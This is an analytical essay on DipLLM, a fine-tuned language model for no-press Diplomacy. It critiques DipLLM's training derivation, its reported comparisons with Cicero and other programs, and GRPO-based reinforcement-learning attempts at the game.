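A language model that writes all its orders in a single answer also generates them in sequence, conditioning each on the earlier ones. Besides the factorization, DipLLM differs from such a model in that it gets a separate prompt for each unit and, as its prompt shows, a short list of orders to choose from.

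### From the target to the training examples

The aim of training is to bring the model's probabilities close to the unit targets. DORA's designers had a direct way of doing this, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe. They trained DORA's network on every candidate in a position at once, counting each in proportion to its probability in the equilibrium. For a language model this would mean processing a long text for every unit in up to 50 joint orders per player. Xu and colleagues instead trained on selected orders and maximised the average of

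$$\exp\{Q^d(s, a^1, \dots, a^d)\} \cdot \log \pi_\phi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1})$$

over the examples, where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model. The logarithm is the same as in ordinary imitation learning. The exponential in front makes some examples count for more, so that an order with a unit-level Q-value of 1 has 2.7 times the influence of an order with a value of 0.

This formula approximates the exact target in several ways. First, Xu and colleagues replaced the sum in the unit-level Q-value with a lower bound, the joint score of the order in the data, because they considered summing over all possible orders to require too much computation. Every unit in a joint order therefore gets the same weight, and a pointless order gets as much credit as the good orders issued with it. In the French example, the exact weight for moving Paris is 4.37. With the bound, the weight is 2.72 when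 the training example pairs that move with Marseilles's support and 1.65 when it pairs it with the move to Spain. Xu and colleagues call the bound tight and say that the best joint order attains it exactly. That is true for the last unit, but the exact value for earlier units is higher than the bound whenever there is more than one way to complete the joint order.

This does limited harm. If the data contained all four joint orders equally often, moving Paris would appear twice, with weights of 2.72 and 1.65, which would add up to the correct 4.37 over the training set. Calculating the sum over the shortlist alone would also take little computation, since the search gives values to at most 50 joint orders per player.

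The derivation also drops a normalising term. The exact target divides the weights for each question by their total, so that every question counts equally. For Marseilles, the total is 4.37 if Paris has moved and 1.86 if it has held. Leaving out the division doesn't change the best answer to either question, but it makes the question where Paris has moved count 2.3 times as much as the other. This wouldn't affect a model that could fit every question perfectly, but a model with limited capacity will tend to fit the questions with large totals best. Large totals are more common for players who are already doing well, so DipLLM may learn less from positions where it has to defend.

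How the joint orders get into the data makes a bigger difference. The last step of the derivation replaces a sum over all possible orders with an average over the orders in the data, which is correct only if every possible order appears equally often. But when Xu and colleagues describe the data, they say they sampled the orders from the search policy. Good orders would then already be common in the data, and the weighting would favour them again. In the appendix, they instead describe the stored order as the one the search found to have the highest joint score. The table shows what a model would learn in each case if it fitted the French example perfectly, with the lower bound used for the weights.

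| Joint orders in the data | Weighted by $\exp(J)$? | Learned probability of move and support |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | Yes | 0.44 |
| Sampled from the search policy | No | 0.44 |
| Sampled from the search policy | Yes | 0.59 |
| Only the one with the highest score | Yes | 1.00 |

Neither description that Xu and colleagues give leads to the target of 0.44. Sampling and weighting together square the target probabilities before rescaling them, so the model's choices become less random than the search's. Storing only the best order removes the randomness, except where similar positions have different best orders. Xu and colleagues do not discuss either effect. Both are inferences from their published equations, and their training code might work differently.

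The double weighting could also be almost harmless. If the search used the original formula, it divided the joint scores by about 0.1 before turning them into probabilities. The joint scores behind the probabilities in the French example would then be a tenth as large, ranging from 0.1 to −0.1, and the weights based on them would be nearly equal. Sampling and weighting together would raise 0.44 only to 0.45. Which case applies depends on the scale of the rewards and on the denominator missing from the paper's formula.

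Xu and colleagues checked one position to see whether the model had moved towards its target. They compared the probabilities that piKL-Hedge, the untuned model and the tuned model gave to opening orders for the army in Munich. (The paper describes the army as England's, but Munich is a German home centre.) The search mostly chose between Silesia and the Ruhr. The untuned model gave both a low probability, and the tuned model gave both a much higher one. This suggests that training moves the model towards the target, but an opening position is an easy test because every game begins with it.

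### What the equilibrium guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues shows that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both players update their policies by the unit-level rule for long enough, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium to within $\beta\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the logarithm of $1/\tau$ for the joint order with the lowest probability under the anchor $\tau$. The proof combines the same result for piKL-Hedge with Theorem 1, which shows that the two procedures are equivalent.

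The margin is wide. If the least likely candidate has a probability of 1% under the anchor, then $\delta$ is 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.46. An outright win is worth 1, so a player might still gain almost half a win by switching to another policy. This is a worst case, and the search may come much closer to equilibrium in practice.

With seven players, even this guarantee no longer holds. Hedge, the same method without the anchor, then converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play for the whole group in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed joint order. The pattern may depend on links between players' choices, which separate players who cannot communicate have no way to reproduce. For piKL-Hedge with more than two players, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* proves only that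 each policy stays near the anchor. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the long-run divergence from the anchor can be at most about 10, which still allows a policy to always play a joint order that the anchor would choose once in 22,000 turns.

Even a true Nash equilibrium would not protect a player whose rivals were following a different one. Suppose a French army in Picardy and a German army in the Ruhr are both next to Belgium, which neither can take alone. France could support the German army's move there, or Germany could support the French one, and either arrangement might be an equilibrium. But if each country follows the arrangement in which it supports the other, both armies support a move that nobody makes. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because policies from different equilibria do equally well against each other.

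Xu and colleagues argue that insights from two-player games often carry over to games with more players, citing the work on DORA and Diplodocus. Those programs show that equilibrium search can be useful in seven-player Diplomacy. But the theory can't replace testing DipLLM in experiments. DORA did poorly among human-like players, and the theorem describes players who keep running the updates, whereas DipLLM is a language model that has learned from a limited sample of the results.

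### The prompt and its list of candidates

For each unit, the program gives the model a prompt with a full description of the game in words. The prompt states the power the model is playing, the season, the location of every unit, the owner of every supply centre and all seven powers' orders from the previous turn. It then lists the orders the model has already chosen this turn, and then the candidate orders for that unit. The prompt ends mid-sentence, and the model completes the sentence with an order from the list of candidates.

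The sample prompt from Xu and colleagues has the model playing Turkey in the spring of 1905. On the previous turn, the Turkish fleet in the Ionian Sea attacked Greece with one support and failed, because an Austrian army in Serbia supported the army in Greece. This time the model has already ordered its army in Bulgaria and its fleet in the Aegean Sea to support another attack by the Ionian fleet, and its Black Sea fleet to support Bulgaria. Only the Ionian fleet is left. Its candidates are:

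- move to the Adriatic Sea, Greece, Naples or Tunisia
- support the army in Bulgaria to Greece
- support the fleet in the Aegean Sea to Greece

The earlier orders nearly determine what the fleet should do. If it moves to Greece, it attacks with a strength of three, and if it does anything else, both supports are void. The two support orders on the list would also be void, because Bulgaria and the Aegean fleet already have orders to stay and give support. The list evidently doesn't account for the earlier orders, so the model has to do that itself.

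The list also leaves out many legal orders. The fleet could hold, or move to the Aegean Sea, Albania, Apulia, the Eastern Mediterranean or the Tyrrhenian Sea. So something has already narrowed the options before the model sees them. For the training examples, the obvious source is the shortlist that piKL-Hedge used. The six entries match the search's limit of six candidates per unit. (That limit might instead mean six joint orders for every unit a player has, similar to SearchBot's rule.)

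Xu and colleagues do not say where the list of candidate orders comes from during play, when the search is switched off. A network such as DipNet might propose the candidates, or a simple rule might cut down the list of legal orders. If DipNet supplies them, a network trained on human games suggests a few sensible orders and Llama chooses among them. DipLLM's own training data would then understate how much Diplomacy data the whole system has learned from.

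A good shortlist could also account for some of the playing strength. The model scored 9.9% against six copies of DipNet when it chose unit by unit without any fine-tuning, which is surprisingly close to an even share for a general model of this size. A program that chose at random from the same candidates could help measure the shortlist's contribution, but Xu and colleagues report no such test.

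## Has DipLLM overtaken Cicero?

DipLLM came out slightly ahead of Cicero in Xu and colleagues' tests. These were all no-press games between programs, so they provide no evidence about negotiation and only a little about play against people. Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract to surpass Cicero with 1.5% of its training data, but they mention only later in the paper that this applies to no-press Diplomacy. In a summary for the general public, they introduce Diplomacy as a game in which players must negotiate, then write that DipLLM "performs even better" than top AI systems without mentioning that the tests allowed no negotiation.

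### The main test

The main test used a pool of five programs: DipLLM, Cicero, DipNet, DORA and DNVI, a version of DORA that started from networks trained on human games. Each game was a 1v6 test between two programs drawn at random. The programs took their orders directly from their networks without searching during play, which saved much computing time.

| Lone program | Sum-of-squares score | Games won outright | Games in which it lost every centre |
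|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM and Cicero score close to each other and far above the other agents. DipLLM leads Cicero by 2.2 points. The reported standard errors for their scores are 0.1 and 0.3 points, which would make the lead about seven times its standard error.

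However, the reported errors are inconsistent. If an outcome occurs in a share $p$ of $n$ independent games, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. DipLLM survived without winning in 50.3% of its games, with a reported error of 0.7 percentage points, which implies about 5,000 games. It lost every centre in 27.4%, with an error of 0.1 points, which implies about 200,000. Both figures come from the same games, and Xu and colleagues do not say how many they ran. If each program played 5,000, DipLLM's lead of 1.8 points in outright wins would be only 2.2 times its standard error. The lead would probably still be real, but it would be much less certain than it looks.

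Xu and colleagues also tested DipLLM in a pool with three general models. DipLLM scored 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights could therefore beat much larger general models of its time at Diplomacy. But GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the other two in January 2025, so we can't infer from this result how DipLLM would do against current models.

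It's also unclear how much help the general models had. Xu and colleagues do not describe their prompts, so o3-mini may have had to write all its orders at once, while DipLLM chose from a short list for each unit. Their tests on Llama show that this difference matters a lot. DipLLM also reportedly won 69.7% of its games and held the most centres in 68.2%, but one of these figures must be wrong. If the second includes outright wins, it can't be lower than the first, and if it excludes them, the two can't add up to more than 100%.

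### Cicero with its search switched on

Meta's team designed Cicero to choose its orders by search, so without search it is only part of the system. Xu and colleagues describe Cicero as a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is the size of its dialogue model, and do not specify which of its networks supplied the orders. They defend the comparison by arguing that search is slow and could be added to any of the programs later. Search can add a lot to a program's strength, as it did for SearchBot, which scored 20.2% against six DipNets with its imitation policy alone and 51.1% with search.

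They therefore ran a second test, in which DipLLM, still without search, played six copies of Cicero that did search. DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3% as they increased Cicero's rounds of search. This is the best evidence for their claim.

They treat 14.3% as the win rate of equal players, which is correct only if every game has an outright winner. When some games end in draws, seven equal players each win less than one game in seven. For example, if 60% of games have a winner, equal players each win 8.6% of games. A program could therefore win less than 14.3% of its games and still be stronger than its six opponents. The sum-of-squares score avoids this problem because the scores in every game add up to 100%, whether or not anyone wins.

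They report that score in a smaller experiment, in which DipLLM was the one to get some search:

| Rounds of search for DipLLM | Score | Won | Survived without winning | Lost every centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% | 47.4% | 37.0% |

The opponent is DipNet in the paper's text but Cicero in the caption. The caption must be right, since DipLLM without search scored 29.4% against six DipNets in another test. The 13.1% win rate in the first row also conflicts with the claim that DipLLM always exceeded 14.3%. It may be a misprint for 14.6%, which would fit that claim and bring the total of the row's three outcomes from 98.5% to 100%, as in the other rows.

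A score of 16.7% is 2.4 points above an even share, so DipLLM's lead over Cicero in this test is modest. Cicero also probably played without search. Ten rounds of search added 3.5 points to DipLLM's score. Xu and colleagues ran this experiment while the paper was under review and call it preliminary because they lacked the computing power for a larger one. No independent group appears to have repeated any of their tests.

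How to interpret the second test depends largely on how much search Cicero had. When it played people, it ran 256 rounds for each of the other six players. If Xu and colleagues gave it only about as many rounds as DipLLM, they tested a much weaker Cicero than the one that played in the league. SearchBot gained a lot from search, so it is a little surprising that search did not put Cicero ahead, and too few rounds would be one explanation.

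Game length may also have mattered. Cicero's league games were scheduled to end after eight game years, in 1908. The one game that Xu and colleagues describe in detail was still going in the autumn of 1910. Cicero may have been at a disadvantage in longer games if Meta's team also trained it for shorter ones.

In that game, DipLLM played England against a French Cicero. In spring 1909 the two were deadlocked in the west, and Russia and Germany were also pressing England. English armies in Burgundy and Picardy tied down the French units in Brest and Gascony, while English fleets in the Irish Sea and the English Channel attacked the thinly defended Mid-Atlantic Ocean. The French retreated to Portugal. England took Spain by autumn 1910 and had conquered all of France a few turns later.

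Xu and colleagues call this a feint and present it as an example of deception. The moves were good, but the game doesn't show that DipLLM planned them as a trick. Its prompt has no record of any plan, and the model could have attacked the Mid-Atlantic simply because the province was weakly defended then.

DipLLM has a clearer advantage in speed. It needs only 10–20% of the time that Cicero takes per turn, although this ratio must depend on how much search Cicero does. A program whose orders were only as strong as Cicero's would still be useful if it produced them five to ten times as fast.

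### Where the gain came from

Xu and colleagues tested what each part of their method contributed by playing different versions of the model against six copies of DipNet. Some versions wrote orders for all their units in a single answer, while others used the factorization and chose an order for one unit at a time. They also report results for two alternative training methods, PPO and DPO.

| Version of the model | Score | Won | Lost every centre |
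|---|---|---|---|
| All orders at once, no fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| All orders at once, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| Unit by unit, no fine-tuning | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Unit by unit, fine-tuned (DipLLM) | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned with PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 1.2% | 0.7% | 61.1% |

Fine-tuning hardly helped the model that wrote all its orders at once, but it added 19.5 points for the model that chose its orders unit by unit. Xu and colleagues conclude that this factorization lets fine-tuning work by making the enormous number of possible combinations manageable.

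The number of combinations can't be the whole explanation, because a model that writes all its orders in one answer could in principle learn the same policy as DipLLM.

The two versions differ in several practical ways that the test doesn't separate. A model that answers in one go would have to work either from a very long list of candidate orders or without a list. Splitting the decision also produces more training examples, ten per turn instead of one for a player with ten units. Without a list, a model writing ten orders may often write illegal ones, which leave the units standing still. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but a model that loses every centre in 95.7% of its games probably has problems besides poor strategy.

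The experiments also leave out a version that chooses unit by unit and copies the orders the search selected, without weighting them by their Q-values. That version might work just as well, so the 19.5 points show that learning from the search's results helps, but not that the weights matter.

DipNet is also a favorable opponent for DipLLM. It supplied both the training positions and the anchor policy, so DipLLM learned orders that do well against players who behave somewhat like DipNet. SearchBot benefited in a similar way, scoring highest against the imitation policy it used to predict the other players. DipLLM scores 29.4% against six DipNets but 16.7% against six Ciceros, mainly because Cicero is stronger and perhaps partly because DipLLM predicts it less well.

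### PPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method. A second network usually estimates how well each situation should turn out, and training scores each action by comparing its result with that estimate. PPO limits how much an action's probability can usefully change in one update, because a large change based on a few lucky games could ruin the policy.

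Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the original model. Developers often use DPO to train chatbots on human judgements, but Xu and colleagues had none, so they labelled their data by the size of the rewards.

DPO scored 1.2%, far below the 9.9% of the model with no fine-tuning. If DPO started from that same unit-by-unit model, which Xu and colleagues do not specify, it made the model much worse. They attribute the low score to noisy labels. Suppose an army in Paris moves to Burgundy in one example and holds in another, and the move gets a higher reward. DPO would teach the model to prefer the move, even if the reward was higher only because Germany happened to leave Burgundy empty or France's other units had better orders.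 DPO also ignores the size of the difference, so a reward of 16% against 15% counts as much as 60% against 2%.

PPO did much better. If it also started from 9.9%, it achieved about 70% of the gain that DipLLM's own training did. Xu and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that their method is better, but they do not say which opponents the model trained against, how many games it played, or how much they tuned PPO's settings, which can strongly affect its results.

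In this comparison, DipLLM's average score and the share of games in which it held the most centres are both 29.3%, and for PPO both are 23.4%. These exact matches suggest that someone may have copied one column into the other. PPO's lower rank probably doesn't depend on the doubtful column, because DipLLM also leads in outright wins, by 25.2% to 20.2%. But one briefly described run is weak evidence that reinforcement learning works less well than learning from search.

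### How much data did it need?

The 1.5% figure is an estimate. Meta's papers do not state exactly how much data their programs used, so Xu and colleagues estimated it from the number of graphics processors. The number of games is hard to estimate this way without knowing how long each game took, which depends on how much searching the program did on every turn.

The 1.5% estimate also looks strange next to the known figures. It implies that Cicero learned from about 33,000 games, since DipLLM used 500. But Meta's team had 125,261 human games, not counting self-play, and 500 is only 0.4% of those. That comparison isn't fair either, because many of the human games contained messages used to teach Cicero to negotiate, which DipLLM never had to learn, so no single percentage describes the saving well.

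More importantly, the 500 games were only the last stage of training. DipNet had learned from more than 150,000 human games, and the search's value network had learned from further games through reinforcement learning. Llama had already learned from a huge amount of text. DipLLM shows that once all of this exists, a general model needs very few additional games to learn to play fairly well.

A comparison with DipNet supports this more modest claim. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama and DipNet on increasing amounts of their dataset and tested each against six copies of the original DipNet. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 9.9%, while DipNet could expect an even share of 14.3% because it was playing copies of itself. With 100 games of training data, Llama scored higher than DipNet, and with 500 games it led by 6.7 points.

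Both programs kept improving as the dataset grew, so they might improve further with more than 500 games. It's less clear why Llama improved faster. Xu and colleagues credit its general reasoning abilities, but they also trained the two programs with different methods, and Llama has about 27 times as many weights as DipNet. Nobody has tested whether a network of Llama's size without its general knowledge would learn more slowly.

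### Stronger opponents than Cicero

Meta's main program for the no-press game was Diplodocus, not Cicero. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament with human players, its two versions ranked first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for the strength of each player's opponents. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of Gunboat Diplomacy, as players call the no-press game.

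Xu and colleagues did not test DipLLM against Diplodocus. They could have, since Meta's public code includes trained versions of both Cicero and Diplodocus, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*. Beating Cicero in games without messages therefore doesn't show that DipLLM is the best no-press program.

Xu and colleagues also left out SearchBot, but it can be compared with DipLLM indirectly because both programs have played against six DipNets. SearchBot scored 51.1% and DipLLM 29.4%, but these scores need adjusting before they can be compared. Earlier researchers gave an outright winner 100% of the score. DipLLM's score against the general models, 60.7%, is lower than its win rate of 69.7%, so Xu and colleagues evidently applied the sum-of-squares formula to won games too.

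By the formula, a winner gets the least when it has 18 centres and a single rival has the other 16:

$$\frac{18^2}{18^2 + 16^2} = 55.9\%$$

Counting each of DipLLM's wins as 100% would therefore add at most 44.1 points per win. DipLLM won 25.2% of these games, so its average would rise by at most 11.1 points, to 40.5%. That is still well below the score of SearchBot, a program from 2020.

But SearchBot could search, and typically took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn. A fairer comparison for DipLLM is a program that also plays directly from its network. Meta's team retrained DipNet with a newer kind of network, still only to imitate people, and this version scored 23.4% against six of the original DipNets. DipLLM seems to be better than a good imitation of human players and worse than a program that searches at length on every turn. It might close the gap if it could search as much as SearchBot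 did, but the experiment with ten rounds is far too small to tell.

### Would the result hold against people?

No human has played in any of DipLLM's reported tests. Results among programs are still a reasonable first guide. Before the human tournament, Meta's team tested its programs in a pool with ten kinds of players, with all seven seats filled at random. Four of the programs then played against people:

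| Program | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

BRBot was trained to score as highly as possible against an imitation of human players. The programs rank in nearly the same order in both columns. The two versions of Diplodocus swap places, but their scores are too close for this to mean much. So results against a varied pool of programs can predict fairly well which programs will do well in games with people. DipLLM's pool was less varied, with only five programs, three of which were very weak without search, and one player faced six identical opponents in every game. DipLLM's small lead over Cicero might not hold against different opponents.

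Over several games, a human might also notice that DipLLM tends to make the same move in similar positions, and start to prepare for it. Programs with fixed weights can't learn from one game to the next, so none of these tests would reveal such a weakness.

The absence of messages further limits the result, though perhaps less than it first seems. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero owes its success more to strategy than to communication, and rated its strategic abilities above those of human players. A no-press test therefore measures an important part of Cicero's strength.

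But choosing orders is a different problem when the players can talk, and DipLLM's prompt, unlike the input to Cicero's planner, doesn't include their messages. In a full-press game, DipLLM would treat a neighbour who had just agreed to an alliance exactly like one who had refused, if the board position were the same.

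## How can a language model learn the game without messages by reinforcement learning?

DipLLM learned from games that DipNet had played, with a search program to pick out the good orders. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the games itself and needs only a rule that turns results into rewards. Xu and colleagues tried this briefly in their PPO run, which did worse than their own method. In January 2026, the engineer Ben Glickenhaus described such an attempt in more detail. He trained Qwen3-14B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 14 billion weights, to play no-press Diplomacy. Like Xu and colleagues, he used LoRA, but his learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). No other no-press run from 2026 appears to be public. The GRPO runs in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used games with negotiation.

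### Scoring a game against its copies

A final score of 20% is a good result for a player who was nearly eliminated but a poor one for a player who was about to win. Reinforcement learning methods therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the model could have expected, from the actual reward and call the difference the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

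For a language model, the second network that supplies PPO's baseline is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems, does without this network. The model answers the same question many times, 64 in that work, and the group's average reward is the baseline. In Diplomacy, the question is a position, and an answer is a game, or part of one, played on from there. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

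$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the following invented example, the model plays France in four copies of the opening position, and the reward is the final score.

| Copy | First order for the army in Paris | Final score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to Burgundy | 30% | +15 points | +1.34 |
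| 2 | Moves to Burgundy | 10% | −5 points | −0.45 |
| 3 | Moves to Picardy | 20% | +5 points | +0.45 |
| 4 | Holds | 0% | −15 points | −1.34 |

The move to Burgundy occurs in one good game and one slightly disappointing one. Its advantages add up to +0.89, so it becomes more probable. Holding becomes less probable, although it may have been harmless and France may have lost the fourth game because of a blunder years later. Such errors average out only over many games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods need, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

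Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the results are close. If France scored 100% in three copies and 98% in the fourth, the fourth would get an advantage of −1.73, which is worse than the −1.34 in the table for losing everything. If all four copies earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

The update then works much as in PPO. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, the program divides its new probability by its old one to get a ratio $\rho$, and maximises the average of

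$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, if a token from a good game had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't increase the objective any further. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty like the one in piKL-Hedge, but the anchor is an earlier version of the language model. The penalty helps preserve the model's ability to write sensible text, but it doesn't teach the model how people play Diplomacy.

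### When the copies drift apart

Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is crude even for a page of mathematics, and more so for a Diplomacy game, which lasts many turns. The four French games start from the same position, but after a year or two France may be winning in one and close to elimination in another. The advantage given to an order from 1904 then mostly reflects what happened before it.

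Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, divide an attempt's result into three parts:

$$R - \mu = \underbrace{(R - Q)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{(Q - V)}_{\text{merit of the action}} + \underbrace{(V - \mu)}_{\text{inherited position}}$$

Here $R$ is the final reward and $\mu$ is the average over all attempts. $V$ is the expected reward from the position the model had reached, and $Q$ is the expected reward once it has chosen its action there. Suppose France averages 15% but has reached a position worth 40% in one copy. It then blunders, which lowers its expected score to 33%, and finishes with 35%. This result is 20 points above average: 2 from luck, −7 from the blunder and 25 from the position it had already reached. Because the total is positive, GRPO makes the blunder more probable.

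A learned value function would estimate $V$ from the position. Subtracting 40% instead of 15% turns the +20 into −5, and the blunder becomes less probable, as it should. Programs built for Diplomacy could learn such a function from human games. Paquette and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final rewards in those games before self-play began, and Bakhtin and colleagues also started Diplodocus's self-play with a value function learned from people. A general language model doesn't start with one, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, there is no established best practice for building one out of a language model, which is one reason to prefer GRPO.

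The group average is still less misleading than the blunder suggests. *ProCredit* (2026) argues that the average of the other attempts remains a valid baseline even when the histories differ, because the action in question had no effect on it. Suppose that in the position worth 40%, the model is equally likely to choose a good order worth 47% or a bad one worth 33%. Measured against the average of 15%, they get +32 and +18. Training pushes both up, but their probabilities can't both rise, so over many games the good order becomes more likely because it gets the larger push. Li, Cao and colleagues call the 25 points that both orders inherit from the position a bias. These points distort the estimate for any single action, but they are added equally to every action in that position, so they cancel out of the average update, although dividing by the standard deviation complicates this somewhat.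 They also make the updates noisier. If only the bad order comes up in a small batch of games, training makes it more likely.

Researchers have tried several ways to make fairer comparisons without a value function. The simplest is to start a new group of copies of the game at every turn, but *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the number of games grows exponentially with the number of turns. Eight copies at each of ten turns would take over a billion games. RTPO makes copies only along one main game, so seven extra copies at each of ten turns require only 70 continuations. It trains the last turn first and works backwards. On tool-use tasks, it did 21.5% better than methods that score whole attempts.

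GiGPO, a method described in *State2State* (2026), needs no extra games. It compares the actions taken in identical situations across different attempts. But in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30–36% of steps had no match. Matches would probably be much rarer in Diplomacy, where seven players move at once and a single unit in a different place makes a new position.

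### Getting the model to write legal orders

A model has to write legal orders before it can learn which orders are good. At first, only about half of Qwen's orders were valid. A unit with an illegal order stands still, so a player with ten units was in effect playing with five. Illegal orders also make it harder to learn from a game's result, since the model may lose because half of its units never moved rather than because its plan was bad.

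Glickenhaus restricted the model's output to legal orders, which raised the valid share to about 75%. In this kind of restriction, a program checks before each token which continuations could still lead to a legal order and sets the probability of all the others to zero. After "the army in Paris moves to", only Brest, Burgundy, Gascony and Picardy remain. If the model had given London 50%, Burgundy 40% and Picardy 10%, the program would remove London and rescale the others to 80% and 20%. DipNet's filter did the same with whole orders. A complete filter would make every order legal, so this one must have let some invalid output through, perhaps two orders for the same unit or an answer that broke off early.

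The probabilities calculated in training should account for the restriction. If the program draws Burgundy with a probability of 80% under the restriction but later calculates the probability as 40% without it, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.5 before the model has changed. Li, Cao and colleagues show that a similar error biases the updates when a model plays with a shortened history but trains on the full one.

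Reinforcement learning alone can also teach a model to make legal moves, at least in a small game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights forfeited 121 of 160 games of a simple board game through illegal or unreadable moves before GRPO training, and none of 154 afterward. It still lost 84 of those 154 games in normal play, all to stronger models. A Diplomacy player must get many more orders right each turn, and the legal orders change with the position, so it makes sense to enforce the rules and save the training for strategy.

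### Rewards for turns and for single orders

Glickenhaus combined a reward for the game's outcome with rewards for individual turns. Like the rewards for centres in DipNet's self-play, turn rewards help show which orders were good, but they can favour a quick gain over a better position later.

He then scored individual orders. A decisive support, without which an attack or defence would fail, got +1.5, and a void support got −1.5. In the opening example, France's support from Gascony would get +1.5, and Austria's support for the move to Silesia would get −1.5. Under plain GRPO, each of these orders would get the same advantage as everything else its player did in the game.

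An older result suggests why supports need this attention. Paquette and colleagues counted how often players supported another power's unit and how many of those supports were decisive:

| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
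| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Self-play made DipNet support its rivals more often but less usefully. Multiplying the two columns shows that the share of its supports that decisively helped another power fell from about 0.75% to 0.48%. Its rewards depended on centres and results, so they did not directly penalise useless supports, a problem that order-level weights address.

Penalties for void supports may also discourage the model from proposing alliances through support orders. A model that loses 1.5 for every void support has a reason to support only its own units, because it can be sure what those will do. But offering support to a neighbour can be worthwhile even if the neighbour moves elsewhere that turn. In games without messages, people supported other powers about as often as in games with messages, although far fewer of those supports were decisive.

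### Who should the model play against?

The other six powers also need players, and the cheapest choice is self-play, in which the same model plays all seven powers. Self-play works very well in two-player games. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached a vastly superhuman level at Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, for a few thousand dollars. One Stratego player's gain is the other's loss, so the two copies have no incentive to avoid attacking each other.

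When seven copies of a model play Diplomacy against each other, they can settle into mutual peace. A model that hasn't learned to coordinate its units usually gains nothing from its first attacks, and if it stops attacking, every power survives and takes its share of a draw. GRPO has particular trouble getting out of this, because when every game in a group ends in the same draw, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

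Self-play that does lead to fighting may still teach a style that works only against copies of the same program, as it did for DORA. Conversely, a program trained on human games lost heavily against six DORAs in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Imitating human play before starting self-play helps somewhat. After self-play, DipNet won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the version that had only imitated people, while that version won 6.2% of its games against six copies of the self-play version.

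A fixed opponent that attacks prevents peace, but the model may learn that opponent's habits instead of the game. DumbBot, a rule-based program that researchers have long used for testing, gives each province a value, ranks its orders by those values and applies some rules to coordinate its units. Such a regular opponent probably has weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit, using tricks that might fail against other players. The risk depends on the opponent. BRBot trained against a fixed imitation of human players and still did well in games with real people.

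A league mixes past versions of the model with simple bots. No single trick works against all of them, and the bots keep attacking even if the past versions do not. But the reward no longer measures progress, because a model that is improving may earn the same reward as before, or less, as better versions join the league. In pure self-play, the reward can't show any progress, since seven copies average an even share however well they play. Measuring progress therefore requires separate games against an opponent that stays the same, such as DumbBot, which Glickenhaus used.

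### What did the training achieve?

The model won 72 of 100 games against DumbBot before the training and 80 of 100 after it. Glickenhaus calls the improvement suggestive but not conclusive, which is fair because the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20. To detect a real gain of 8 points reliably, he would have needed about 440 games with each version.

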